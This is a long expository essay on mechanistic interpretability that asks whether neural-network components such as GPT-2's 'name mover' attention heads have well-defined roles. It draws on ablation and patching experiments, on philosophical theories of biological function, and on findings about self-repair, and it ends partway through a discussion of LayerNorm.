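# Does a Component of a Neural Network Have a Well-Defined Role?

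## Network components and how their roles are tested

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains the behavior of neural networks by examining their internal parts. Researchers divide a trained network into components that they can single out and change, such as attention heads, neurons or whole layers, and assign each one a role. For example, they have described attention heads that copy names and neurons that respond to curves in images. Training adjusts the network's weights automatically, and no one designs or labels the components for these roles, so every role begins as a researcher's hypothesis. It is an open question whether such a role is a stable fact about the component or depends on the task, the input, the rest of the network and the test used.

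According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work on image models that began to appear in 2020, but by then language researchers had already been linking single neurons to sentiment and syntax for several years. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: decomposing the network, describing what each part does, and checking the description.

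### The parts of a transformer

Today's large language models are mostly transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. For each token, it keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer computes an output from this vector and adds it to the vector. The vector at any depth is therefore the starting encoding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the network rescales the sum and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding, to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities.

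Much of the evidence for roles starts with multiplying one component's output by the unembedding to see which tokens' logits it raises or lowers. Researchers can do this for a component alone because every component's output is one term in a sum.

Attention heads move information between positions. An attention layer contains several of them, running in parallel, and their outputs simply add. For a head at position $i$ the output is

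$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at an earlier (or the same) position $j$. The number $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$; the shares add up to 1. The head gets them by comparing $x_i$ with each $x_j$ through a fixed matrix, $W_{QK}$. Another fixed matrix, $W_{OV}$, determines what the head copies from a position once it attends there. So a head has two halves, one for where it looks and one for what it copies, and a researcher can study them separately. Training fixes both matrices for good, but the attention shares change with every input.

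After the attention heads, each layer usually has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of units called neurons that works on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function to get its activation. It then multiplies a fixed vector by that activation and adds the result to the stream. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to hope that single neurons correspond to single, nameable properties of the input.

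Often they do not. A component is polysemantic if it does several unrelated things, as when one neuron activates for topics that have nothing in common. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trace this to a shortage of room. They use "feature" loosely for a property of the input that the network represents, typically as a direction in the space of activations. Superposition is the storage of more features than the space has dimensions, by giving them directions that are almost but not quite at right angles. Their experiment trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of features $x$ into fewer numbers and then recover it, using

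$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were usually present kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature appeared only rarely, the network packed in more than two and put up with some interference between them. If large models do the same, a neuron will usually hold a share of several features.

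That possibility has led many researchers to study learned features instead of neurons. They train a second, small network to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and treat each direction as a candidate part. Sharkey and colleagues think some such alternative is needed, since heads are polysemantic too and some representations seem to spread over several layers. But they also list drawbacks. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with a reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million learned features, the model performed only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features also depend on the text used to find them. Dictionaries trained on ordinary web-style text generally lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chat transcripts had one. Switching to learned features therefore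 changes which parts receive roles, but those roles still depend on the researcher's choices.

### Ablation and activation patching

The standard example in this literature is a sentence of the form "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary". In the second clause, John is the subject and Mary the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the task is performed by GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, which is very small by current standards. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences, the average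 difference was 3.56, and the model ranked the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

A researcher can test whether a head matters for this by ablating it, which means replacing its output with something uninformative, running the rest of the network, and measuring how much the logit difference changes. It is hard to decide what counts as uninformative.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. It is easy to do, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Later layers may rely on the component's average output as a constant, in which case removing it does damage unrelated to the task.

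Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts, so the result depends heavily on which prompts are chosen. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "Mary and John went to the store; Alice gave a drink to". The average keeps what those sentences share, such as the position of a name, but loses which name it is and the fact that a name is repeated in the original sentences. If they had averaged over the original sentences, which all repeat a name, that fact would have survived the ablation and continued to help the model. In general, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes, mean ablation deletes only the information that varies across the reference prompts.

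Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on some other prompt. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls this probably the most principled option, because every replacement is a value that occurs in the network, whereas an average of many outputs may resemble none of them.

Activation patching turns resampling into a more precise instrument. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect. Run the model on the source prompt and save its activations. Run it on the destination prompt, overwrite one component's activation with the saved one, and see whether the output shifts toward the source prompt's answer. A large shift means that the component carries something about the difference between the prompts, and the researcher decides what that difference is. Suppose the original is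 the Mary-and-John sentence:

| Altered prompt | What changes |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … **Mary** gave a drink to | The answer is now John, and the answer's position moves from first name to second |
| **John and Mary** … **Mary** gave a drink to | The answer is now John, but it still stands first |
| Mary and John … **Alice** gave a drink to | No name is repeated, so the task itself disappears |

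A head that tracks only the position of the answer would show up with the first alteration but not with the second, even though the head itself is the same in both experiments.

The direction of patching also matters. A researcher can put altered activations into the original run to see what breaks the behavior, or put original activations into the altered run to see what restores it. Either test alone can miss components that the other would find. Heimersheim and Nanda give two simple cases. If the behavior needs both of two heads, breaking either one disrupts it, but restoring only one has no effect because the other still carries the wrong value. If either head is enough, the behavior survives when one is broken, and restoring either one brings it back.

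### Direct and total effect

Ablating a head can change the output in two ways. The head's own term in the final sum changes, and later components that read the residual stream may change their outputs in response. The total effect is the change in the output when the head is changed and the rest of the network recomputes. The direct effect is the change that comes only from what the head itself sends to the output, with later heads held fixed.

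Wang and colleagues devised path patching to measure direct effects. They ran the model on an original sentence and its three-name counterpart and stored all the head outputs. Then they ran the original again, replacing one head's output with its output from the three-name sentence and holding every other head at its stored original value, and measured the new logit difference. They let the MLP layers recompute, so "direct" here means "not through another attention head". Path patching can also measure a head's effect on a particular later head instead of the output, so researchers can work backward from the heads that act on the logits to the heads that act on those.

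### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backward in this way and arrived at a circuit, a set of connected components that are supposed to carry out the task together. It has 26 heads in seven classes. In the usual notation, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | Behavior in the Mary-and-John sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
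| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal where it was |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first "John"; give a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from John |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
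| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Matter little until the name movers are gone |

When the heads outside the circuit were mean-ablated, the model kept 87% of its logit difference between the correct and wrong names. This test left the MLP layers in place, but the model also needs them for the task. When all the MLP layers after the first were removed, the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

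Some of these labels have better evidence than others. Wang and colleagues called heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy" members of their classes because they also attend to other tokens. They examined the S-inhibition heads much more closely. By patching in those heads' outputs from altered sentences, they separated two signals, one for the position of the repeated name and one for its identity. They coded each signal as +1 if intact and −1 if reversed, with 0 for an identity signal from an unrelated name. The logit difference was close to $2.31 \times \text{position} + 0.99 \times \text{identity}$, so position had more than twice the effect of identity. The formula's average error was 7% of the normal logit difference.

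### How the name movers got their name

Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 first stood out because they had the largest direct effects on the logit difference toward the correct name. Wang and colleagues then found that, at the last token, these heads gave on average 0.59 of their attention to the correct name. They hypothesized that the heads attend to the correct name and copy whatever they attend to. Across 500 sentences, the more attention a head gave to a name, the more strongly its output favored that name, with a correlation above 0.81.

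The remaining test did not use the heads' attention patterns. The team took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's $W_{OV}$ matrix, as though the head were attending only to that name, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

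*MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurements with new software and again found the same three heads on top, with copying scores of 96% to 100%. It cautions, though, that attention patterns and a tendency to copy do not show that a head copied the answer on a given run. The three heads also did not all behave alike. Altering what the S-inhibition heads send to 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference, as expected from the circuit, but the same change for 9.6 raised it slightly.

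The three name movers have the largest direct effects of any heads, but their total effect is close to zero, which is awkward for the account. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. In the replication by Bayat Makou and colleagues, it rose slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, averaged over eight sets of prompts and measured a drop of about 0.30 under mean ablation, but the same paper's figures for zero ablation imply a rise of about 0.1. Even the sign of the total effect therefore depends on what replaces the heads' output. The total effect is small partly because the backup heads change their output when the name movers are ablated.

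A researcher who started by measuring total effects might never have singled out these heads. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, did something similar. They altered the second "John" in each sentence, restored whole heads one at a time, and detected at most one of the three name movers. Which other heads they detected depended on how they altered the name. When they added random noise to it instead of swapping it for the other name, head 0.10 appeared to hurt performance, though Wang and colleagues had found that it helps.

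The label is still used. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists the circuit's "canonical" heads and their roles. But the label rests on several kinds of evidence, which differ in how much they depend on the test sentences. The copying score comes from the head's weights and doesn't depend on those sentences, although it covers only names and assumes perfect attention. The attention figure comes from sentences built on 15 templates. The direct effect depends on those templates, on the three-name sentences chosen for comparison, and on a procedure that stops other heads from responding.

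Other labels in the circuit have proved incomplete. Wang and colleagues noted that the circuit's induction heads, known from earlier work for continuing repeated sequences, here signal a position. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined the negative name mover 10.7 on ordinary web text and gave it a broader description that is not specific to names. It is therefore unclear whether "name mover" describes head 9.9 in general or only on this task and under this test.

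## What philosophers mean by the function of a part

Whether "name mover" fits head 9.9 in general depends partly on what a role is. Philosophers of biology have argued about this since the 1970s, using hearts and kidneys as examples. The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Biological Functions* describes two accounts that have dominated the debate since the 1980s. The causal-role account defines a part's function as what it does within a larger system, while the selected-effects account defines it as the effect that explains why selection favored the part. The two accounts require different evidence, and neither equates a part's function with the result of ablating it.

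### Contributing to a capacity

The causal-role account goes back to Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975). Earlier philosophers had assumed that stating a part's function explains why the part is there. On this view, vertebrates have hearts because their blood must circulate. Cummins objected that an artificial pump can also circulate blood, so nobody can deduce from the circulation that there is a heart.

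The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to close this gap by treating the part as necessary. Cummins replied that this fails even if "necessary" means "necessary in normal circumstances". The function of the left kidney is to remove waste from the blood, but a healthy person could manage without it because the right kidney would remove the waste. If a part had to be necessary to have a function, scientists who at first knew only of the left kidney would have been wrong in everything they said about its function.

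The same reasoning applies to ablation. Ablating all three name movers barely changes the logit difference, so if a function had to be necessary, these heads would have almost none on this task. If they are like kidneys, the result shows only that something else can take over. (Philosophers of causation discuss related cases as pre-emption and overdetermination, and biologists use "degeneracy" for different parts that can do one job.)

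Cummins started instead from something the whole system can do. An assembly line can produce a car because each worker can do a simpler task and the tasks follow one another in a certain order. A worker may also be able to sing, but singing plays no part in explaining how the line makes cars. In general, a part $x$ of a system $s$ has the function of doing $\varphi$, relative to an analysis $A$ of the system's capacity to do $\psi$, when two conditions hold:

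1. $x$ is able to do $\varphi$ in $s$.
2. $A$ adequately explains how $s$ can do $\psi$, and $x$'s ability to do $\varphi$ is part of that explanation.

The analysis can be wrong even though the researcher chooses $\psi$, so the function isn't arbitrary. An assembly line that makes several products may use a worker's skill for only one of them, and the worker then has that function only relative to that product.

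This definition allows some trivial functions. Making a throbbing noise counts as a function of the heart, for example, because it helps explain the noise of the circulatory system as a whole. Cummins accepted that no sharp line separates trivial functions from the rest. He thought an analysis more worthwhile when the parts' abilities are simpler than the system's and different in kind, and when more of the explanation comes from how the parts are organized. The analysis of the indirect-object circuit does fairly well by this standard. It explains how the model picks the right name in terms of detecting a repetition, signaling a position and copying a token, which are all different kinds of task from picking the right name.

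### Parts of mechanisms

Carl Craver's *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy* (2001) combined this account with a theory of mechanisms. A mechanism is a set of parts whose organized activities produce some phenomenon. To describe a part's role, a researcher has to say where it sits in that organization, when it acts and what it acts on. Craver distinguished this from describing the part in isolation. A heart on its own contracts, but it distributes oxygen only in a body with vessels and blood. A third kind of description explains what the part does in terms of its own components, such as how muscle cells make the heart contract.

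A part's role depends on which phenomenon someone wants to explain, because the phenomenon determines what belongs to the mechanism. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply this point to neural networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, where they criticize the search for a single correct way to divide a network. Dictionaries of learned features, for instance, split one feature into several finer ones when researchers change the settings, and researchers often take this as a sign that they have not yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without asking which is the true level. They think the best division depends on the purpose, so the one that helps someone control a model's output may not help detect deception.

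*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) takes nearly the opposite position, arguing that a network contains one ideal explanation of its own behavior, which researchers try to extract. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so matching the final output isn't enough. But this match is defined over a particular distribution of inputs, so a head's place in the ideal explanation might change when the distribution does, even if each distribution has only one such explanation.

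The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Williams and colleagues want a division to support prediction and intervention, and a bad one will fail at both, so they don't claim that researchers can assign any role they like. They also point to causal abstraction, a formal method for relating a simple description of a computation to a detailed one, as a way for descriptions at several levels to be correct together. Once a researcher has named a behavior and a level, whether head 9.9 contributes to that behavior is a matter of fact.

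A part's contribution can be defined in terms of causation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) uses an account of causation based on interventions, in which $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$ if some change to $X$ would change $Y$ while every other variable stays fixed. Path patching comes close to this definition, but ordinary ablation does not, because it lets later components change too.

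Finding information in a component isn't enough to show that the component contributes to what the network does. Millière and Buckner compare this with throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use it. Similarly, a classifier trained on a head's output might recover a name that no later component uses. Millière and Buckner also consider attention patterns far too weak a basis for strong conclusions about how information flows through a network.

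Together, these accounts give one useful sense of "role", a component's contribution, which is the difference it makes to a named behavior, given the rest of the network and a stated comparison. The named behavior comes from Cummins and Craver, and the idea of a difference comes from the intervention account. The other two conditions are needed because of cases like the kidneys, where removing the left one makes little difference if the right one works and a large difference if it doesn't.

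### One function or many: the case of brain regions

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when one region is active in many tasks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the typical textbook claim that a function of area MT in the brain's visual system is to process information about motion. But neurons in MT also respond to differences between the two eyes' images, which indicate depth, and electrically stimulating the area can alter judgments of depth.

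One response is to look for a broader description. In a 2005 paper, *Functional Ontologies for Cognition*, Cathy Price and Karl Friston considered a region on the underside of the brain's left hemisphere that many researchers had linked to recognizing written words. The region also responds in tasks with no written words, such as naming pictures. They argued that its label should cover everything it does, and suggested "sensorimotor integration". This keeps one function per region, but the label is so broad that it fits many other regions and is little help in predicting what this one will do in a particular task.

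In *A Contextualist Approach to Functional Localization in the Brain* (2016), Daniel Burnston argued that a brain region can have different functions in different contexts. One of his main examples was visual area MT, whose activity carries information about motion in some conditions and about depth in others. Neither has to be its real function, and researchers can find out how far each description generalizes. If every experiment were given its own function, those functions would not help predict the next result, so contextualism is informative only if the contexts are broad enough to cover untested cases.

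Someone labeling an attention head can use either strategy. McDougall and colleagues took something like Price and Friston's approach with head 10.7, and their broader description was still precise enough to test. For another head, the best summary might be a list of jobs, each with the kind of text where the head does it. Either answer would describe what the head typically does across ordinary text, which researchers can't establish by studying a single task, however carefully.

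### Lesions in a microprocessor

Usually no one knows the true function of a brain region, so it is hard to check whether removing the region would reveal it. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording avoided this problem in their 2017 paper *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by studying a chip that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502 from the 1970s. They applied the methods of neuroscience to a detailed simulation of the chip, which has about 3,500 transistors, and treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviors.

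For the lesion experiment, they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Disabling one of the remaining few hundred stopped some games but not others, and in some cases stopped only one. By a common form of reasoning from brain damage, a transistor needed only for *Donkey Kong* would be a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

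No transistor on the chip is specific to *Donkey Kong*. A transistor is a switch, and groups of them carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, that any program can use. A transistor can look specific to *Donkey Kong* merely because the other two games don't depend on the operation it supports. If a fourth game did depend on it, the label would be wrong, even though the chip hadn't changed.

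The lesion results were correct. *Donkey Kong* failed to start without that transistor, so the experiment measured the transistor's contribution to starting the game. The mistake is to infer from this what the transistor does whenever it operates. Jonas and Kording had a similar problem when they only observed the chip. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of them has the job of representing brightness.

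Even in a language model, "this task needs the head" doesn't imply "the head is for this task", though there are reasons to expect better results than with transistors. A transistor is far too simple to contain anything about a game, whereas each attention head in GPT-2 small has almost 200,000 weights and could hold something quite specific. Researchers can also measure gradual changes in the logits and use mean ablation instead of breaking a head outright. The number of tasks in the comparison still matters, however, and three is very few.

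The transistor's design provided the correct general description of it, which was the output it gives for each input. A component of a network has a similar description, its input-output rule, which specifies the output its fixed weights produce for any input it could receive. This corresponds roughly to Craver's description of a part in isolation. In one sense, researchers already know the rule for every head, because they have the weights and the formula. But it is hard to find a short description of the rule that people can use.

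### The effect for which a part was selected

None of the senses of role so far depends on how the part came to exist. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that the function of $X$ is $Z$ when $X$ is there because it does $Z$, and $Z$ results from $X$ being there. Hearts both pump and make noise, but they are there because they pump. Cummins complained that this use of "because" needed as much explanation as "function" did.

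Later versions used natural selection to explain it. Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defined the proper function of a trait as the effect for which natural selection favored it. In her fuller definition, as quoted by Buller, a part's function is whatever parts of its type did that made the organism's ancestors fitter and caused the genotype behind the part to be selected. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, saw most work after 1973 as a refinement of Wright's idea, but noted that several of the philosophers involved resisted this reading. Millikan was one of them, and wrote in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) that her analysis and Wright's did not overlap at all.

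Under Millikan's definition, a part can have $F$ as its proper function in two ways. It may be copied, directly or through other copies, from earlier items that did $F$, and exist partly because they did $F$. Or it may be produced by a device whose own function is to bring about $F$, and which normally does so by producing items like it. Millikan called functions of the second kind "derived".

Millikan's main argument is that a part can have a function it cannot perform. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, and a can opener that opens nothing is still a can opener. Cummins's definition requires that a part be able to perform its function, so it gives the diseased heart no such function. Millikan argued that pointing out that normal hearts can pump doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't explain why the diseased heart belongs with them. A function also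 isn't always what a part usually does. An animal's mating display has the function of attracting a mate, even though most performances may fail to attract one.

Her account also has a strange consequence, which she accepted. If scattered molecules came together by accident to form an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would pump blood, but pumping would not be its function, because the heart would lack the right history. She replied that in practice, anything as complex and well organized as a heart has a history of selection. What a part does now is therefore excellent evidence of its function, even though the function itself depends on that history.

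The two accounts can coexist for some purposes. Millikan pointed out that clouds function as rain producers in the water cycle, as Cummins's definition implies, though they have no purpose. She thought Cummins was explaining what it is to function *as* something, while she was explaining what it is to *have* a function. Neander (2017) was less willing to separate the accounts in this way. *Functional analysis and the species design* argues that explanations of how brains operate use both a minimal notion of function and a notion of normal, proper function, and that neither is the one Cummins originally defined.

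### Does training select?

Training favored some of the weights in GPT-2's attention heads over others, but papers differ on whether this is the kind of selection that gives a part its function. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a form of artificial selection, in which the function of a set of weights is its role in reducing the loss, a measure of prediction error. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise groups training with natural selection, as processes that determine which dispositions last. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) grants that models undergo something like learning but finds it less clear that this is the relevant kind of selection.

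The method of training is gradient descent. At each step the training program estimates how the loss $L$ would change with a tiny change in each weight, and then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ stands for all the weights at step $t$, $\nabla L$ for the list of estimated effects, and $\eta$ for the step size.

In one respect, gradient descent fits the idea of a selected effect better than evolution does. Cummins argued that natural selection can't explain why an organism has a part, because mutations arise regardless of what they will do. Selection can remove bad genetic plans from the population but can't rewrite a plan. Gradient descent does rewrite a head's weights, and each change depends on how that head was affecting the loss, so the head's effects help to explain why it has the weights it has.

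But the weights all change together, which seems to leave no fact about what any one head was selected for. The mathematics partly answers this objection. For a small enough step, the change in the loss is approximately a sum with one term for each component $c$:

$$L(w_{t+1}) - L(w_t) \approx -\eta \sum_c \lVert \nabla_c L(w_t) \rVert^2$$

where $\nabla_c L$ is the part of the gradient that belongs to that component's weights. So at each step every component has its own share of the improvement, even though they all move at once. The optimizers that train large models adjust the step size for each weight, but a similar sum applies to them.

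This doesn't fully answer the objection. The approximation leaves out interactions between changes, which grow with the size of the step. Each share also depends on the state of the other components at the time. For example, it may have become useful for head 9.9 to copy the name it attends to only after earlier heads had begun to steer its attention. If those heads had developed in another way, training might have changed 9.9 differently. Genes depend on one another too. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) recalls the long dispute among biologists over whether selection acts on genes, organisms, groups or all of these. The corresponding question for a network is whether training selects weights, heads or only the network as a whole.

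A bigger difference from evolution is that training has no obvious population. In nature, animals with a trait can leave more offspring than animals without it. Training usually produces one network, with no rival copy that lacks head 9.9. In *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, Garson (2016) no longer requires reproduction; a trait need only help its bearer persist where others do not. But in *Functions and Populations*, Garson (2024) still requires a population of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. Critics have attacked this condition.

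The heads or their weights could perhaps form such a population. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) suggests something similar when it treats the random initial weights as variation, from which gradient descent amplifies the useful patterns. Heads do affect one another, since once one head has reduced an error, less of it remains for the others to reduce. But training doesn't eliminate any heads, and GPT-2 small has 144 at both the start and the end. Training may also build a useful pattern that was not recognizably present at the start.

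Millikan's derived functions offer a way around the population problem. Roloff defends them in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* as a way to cover traits that arise within a lifetime. People designed the training program to produce good predictions, so the heads it makes could inherit that purpose without having competed. But this alone gives all 144 heads the same function of improving predictions, and doesn't explain why one would be for copying and another for detecting repetition.

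It seems safest to define the selected role more modestly, as the effect for which training shaped or kept a component's weights. This definition requires only that the effect influenced the weights through the loss, and leaves open whether training is selection in the biologists' sense. It also allows the role to change. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* gives the example of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner before children turned it into a toy. Later training might likewise give a head a new role, and its weights would then have more than one causal history.

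The selected role may also be more limited than the label suggests. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), a model's initial training rewards only predicting text, so it is arguably difficult to find functions there that are directed at things in the world. For a name mover, that would favor a description such as "raises the probability of a name that appeared earlier" over "identifies who received the drink".

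### Four senses of "role" in one attention head

Head 9.9 shows how these senses can differ.

| Sense of "role" | Definition | What is known for head 9.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output rule | The output its fixed weights produce for any input it could receive | When it attends to a name, it usually copies that name; the copying test covers only names |
| Typical behavior | A description of what it does across ordinary text | Sentences from 15 templates can't settle this |
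| Contribution | The difference it makes to a named behavior, given the rest of the network and a stated comparison | A large direct effect in favor of the correct name, compared with three-name sentences; ablating it along with 9.6 and 10.0 changes the logit difference very little |
| Selected role | The effect for which training shaped or kept its weights | Unknown; the test sentences contain no evidence about training |

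Each of these can change without the others. If someone disabled the backup heads, the total effect of removing 9.9 and the other name movers would probably rise, but the weights of 9.9 and their history would stay the same. If the model processed only computer code, the head's typical behavior might look quite different, again with the same weights. And if a random number generator happened to produce the finished weights of GPT-2 small, the resulting network would have the same rules, behavior and contributions as the original, but training would not have selected any of its heads for anything.

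They also diverge when another part of the network is damaged. Without the S-inhibition heads, head 9.9 may attend to the wrong person and copy that name instead. It would still follow the same input-output rule, copying what it attends to, but its contribution to choosing the right name would shrink or even reverse. Whether the head would be malfunctioning depends on its selected role. It would be if training shaped it to produce the correct name, but not if training shaped it to copy whatever earlier heads direct it to, in which case the fault would lie with the missing heads.

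The selected role is the hardest of the four to establish. The indirect-object pattern makes up only a small part of GPT-2's training text, so the head may owe its weights mostly to other situations in which copying an earlier word helped. To find out, researchers would have to use saved copies of the model from during training to test which of the head's effects were lowering the loss as its weights took shape. Ablating the head in the finished model can't settle this, because it measures only a contribution, and the result depends on how the remaining heads respond.

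## Removing one component: backup heads and self-repair

Later components sometimes respond to an ablation in ways that partly preserve the behavior. Researchers call this self-repair.

Wang and colleagues found backup heads by accident. Most classes of head in their indirect-object circuit had several members, so they checked whether they had missed any name movers. Ablating the three known name movers together barely lowered the logit difference, so they ran path patching again on the ablated network. They called the eight heads that now had the largest direct effects "backup name movers".

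The eight heads already behaved differently from one another before the ablation. Four behaved much like name movers. Two attended equally to "Mary" and "John" and copied both names. Another mostly copied the first "John", and the last seemed to track the subjects of clauses, which led it to copy the second "John". Wang and colleagues had chosen the heads by the size of their direct effect after the ablation, not by how much that effect had grown.

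They suggested that the backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero so that a network learns not to depend on any one of them. If so, the backup heads would have a selected role as substitutes, because training would have kept them for compensating for missing activations.

### Repair after the loss of a whole layer

Dropout turned out not to be necessary for self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, a Google DeepMind team studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. On each prompt they ablated one layer at a time, using its outputs on 15 other prompts as replacements. Before and after each ablation, they measured every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer.

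For most layers and prompts tested, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect. It should normally be at least as large, since it includes any damage to later layers that use the missing output. On one prompt, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 raise the answer's logit by substantially more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers who found this named it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

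Late MLP layers also helped to restore the answer. In the intact model they had lowered the logit of the top answer, and after the ablation they lowered it by less. When a middle layer was ablated, the changes in attention and MLP layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention layers did more of the repair after early ablations, but after an ablation at layer 23 of 32, nearly all of it came from the MLP layers.

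The team used a toy calculation to show why a total effect of zero is ambiguous. Suppose an early component normally outputs $u$, a later one outputs $f$, and the network's output is their sum. In one network, $f$ is always the negative of the early component's output, so the sum is 0 with or without the ablation of the early component. In another, $f$ is normally 0 but becomes $u$ when the early component is ablated, so the sum is $u$ either way. The ablation has no total effect in either network, but the later component always cancels the early one's output in the first, while the early component normally produces the whole result in the second. A researcher can tell the two networks apart only by measuring the later component as well.

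### Single heads on ordinary text

A whole layer is a large piece to remove, and prompts about facts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on a million tokens of the general text in its training data. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and defined

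$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit, ablating it changes its direct effect by about −0.5. If the logit then falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Repair was common among heads in later layers, in this model and in others of different sizes and families. It was usually partial, so ablating a head still did some damage on average. The amount of repair varied enormously from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens there was almost none, while on others it exceeded the head's original direct effect, so the model did better without the head. One head in Pythia-410M often had large direct effects, but the change in the logit after ablating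 it was not clearly related to them. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation or follow simple rules.

Part of it came from LayerNorm, the rescaling step before the unembedding. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the length of the vector. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the vector and gives a smaller divisor, $S'$. All the remaining contributions to the logit then grow:

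$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose that the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and removing the head subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.50, although no other head or neuron has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimated that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treated the figure as a rough indication because the fractions were erratic.

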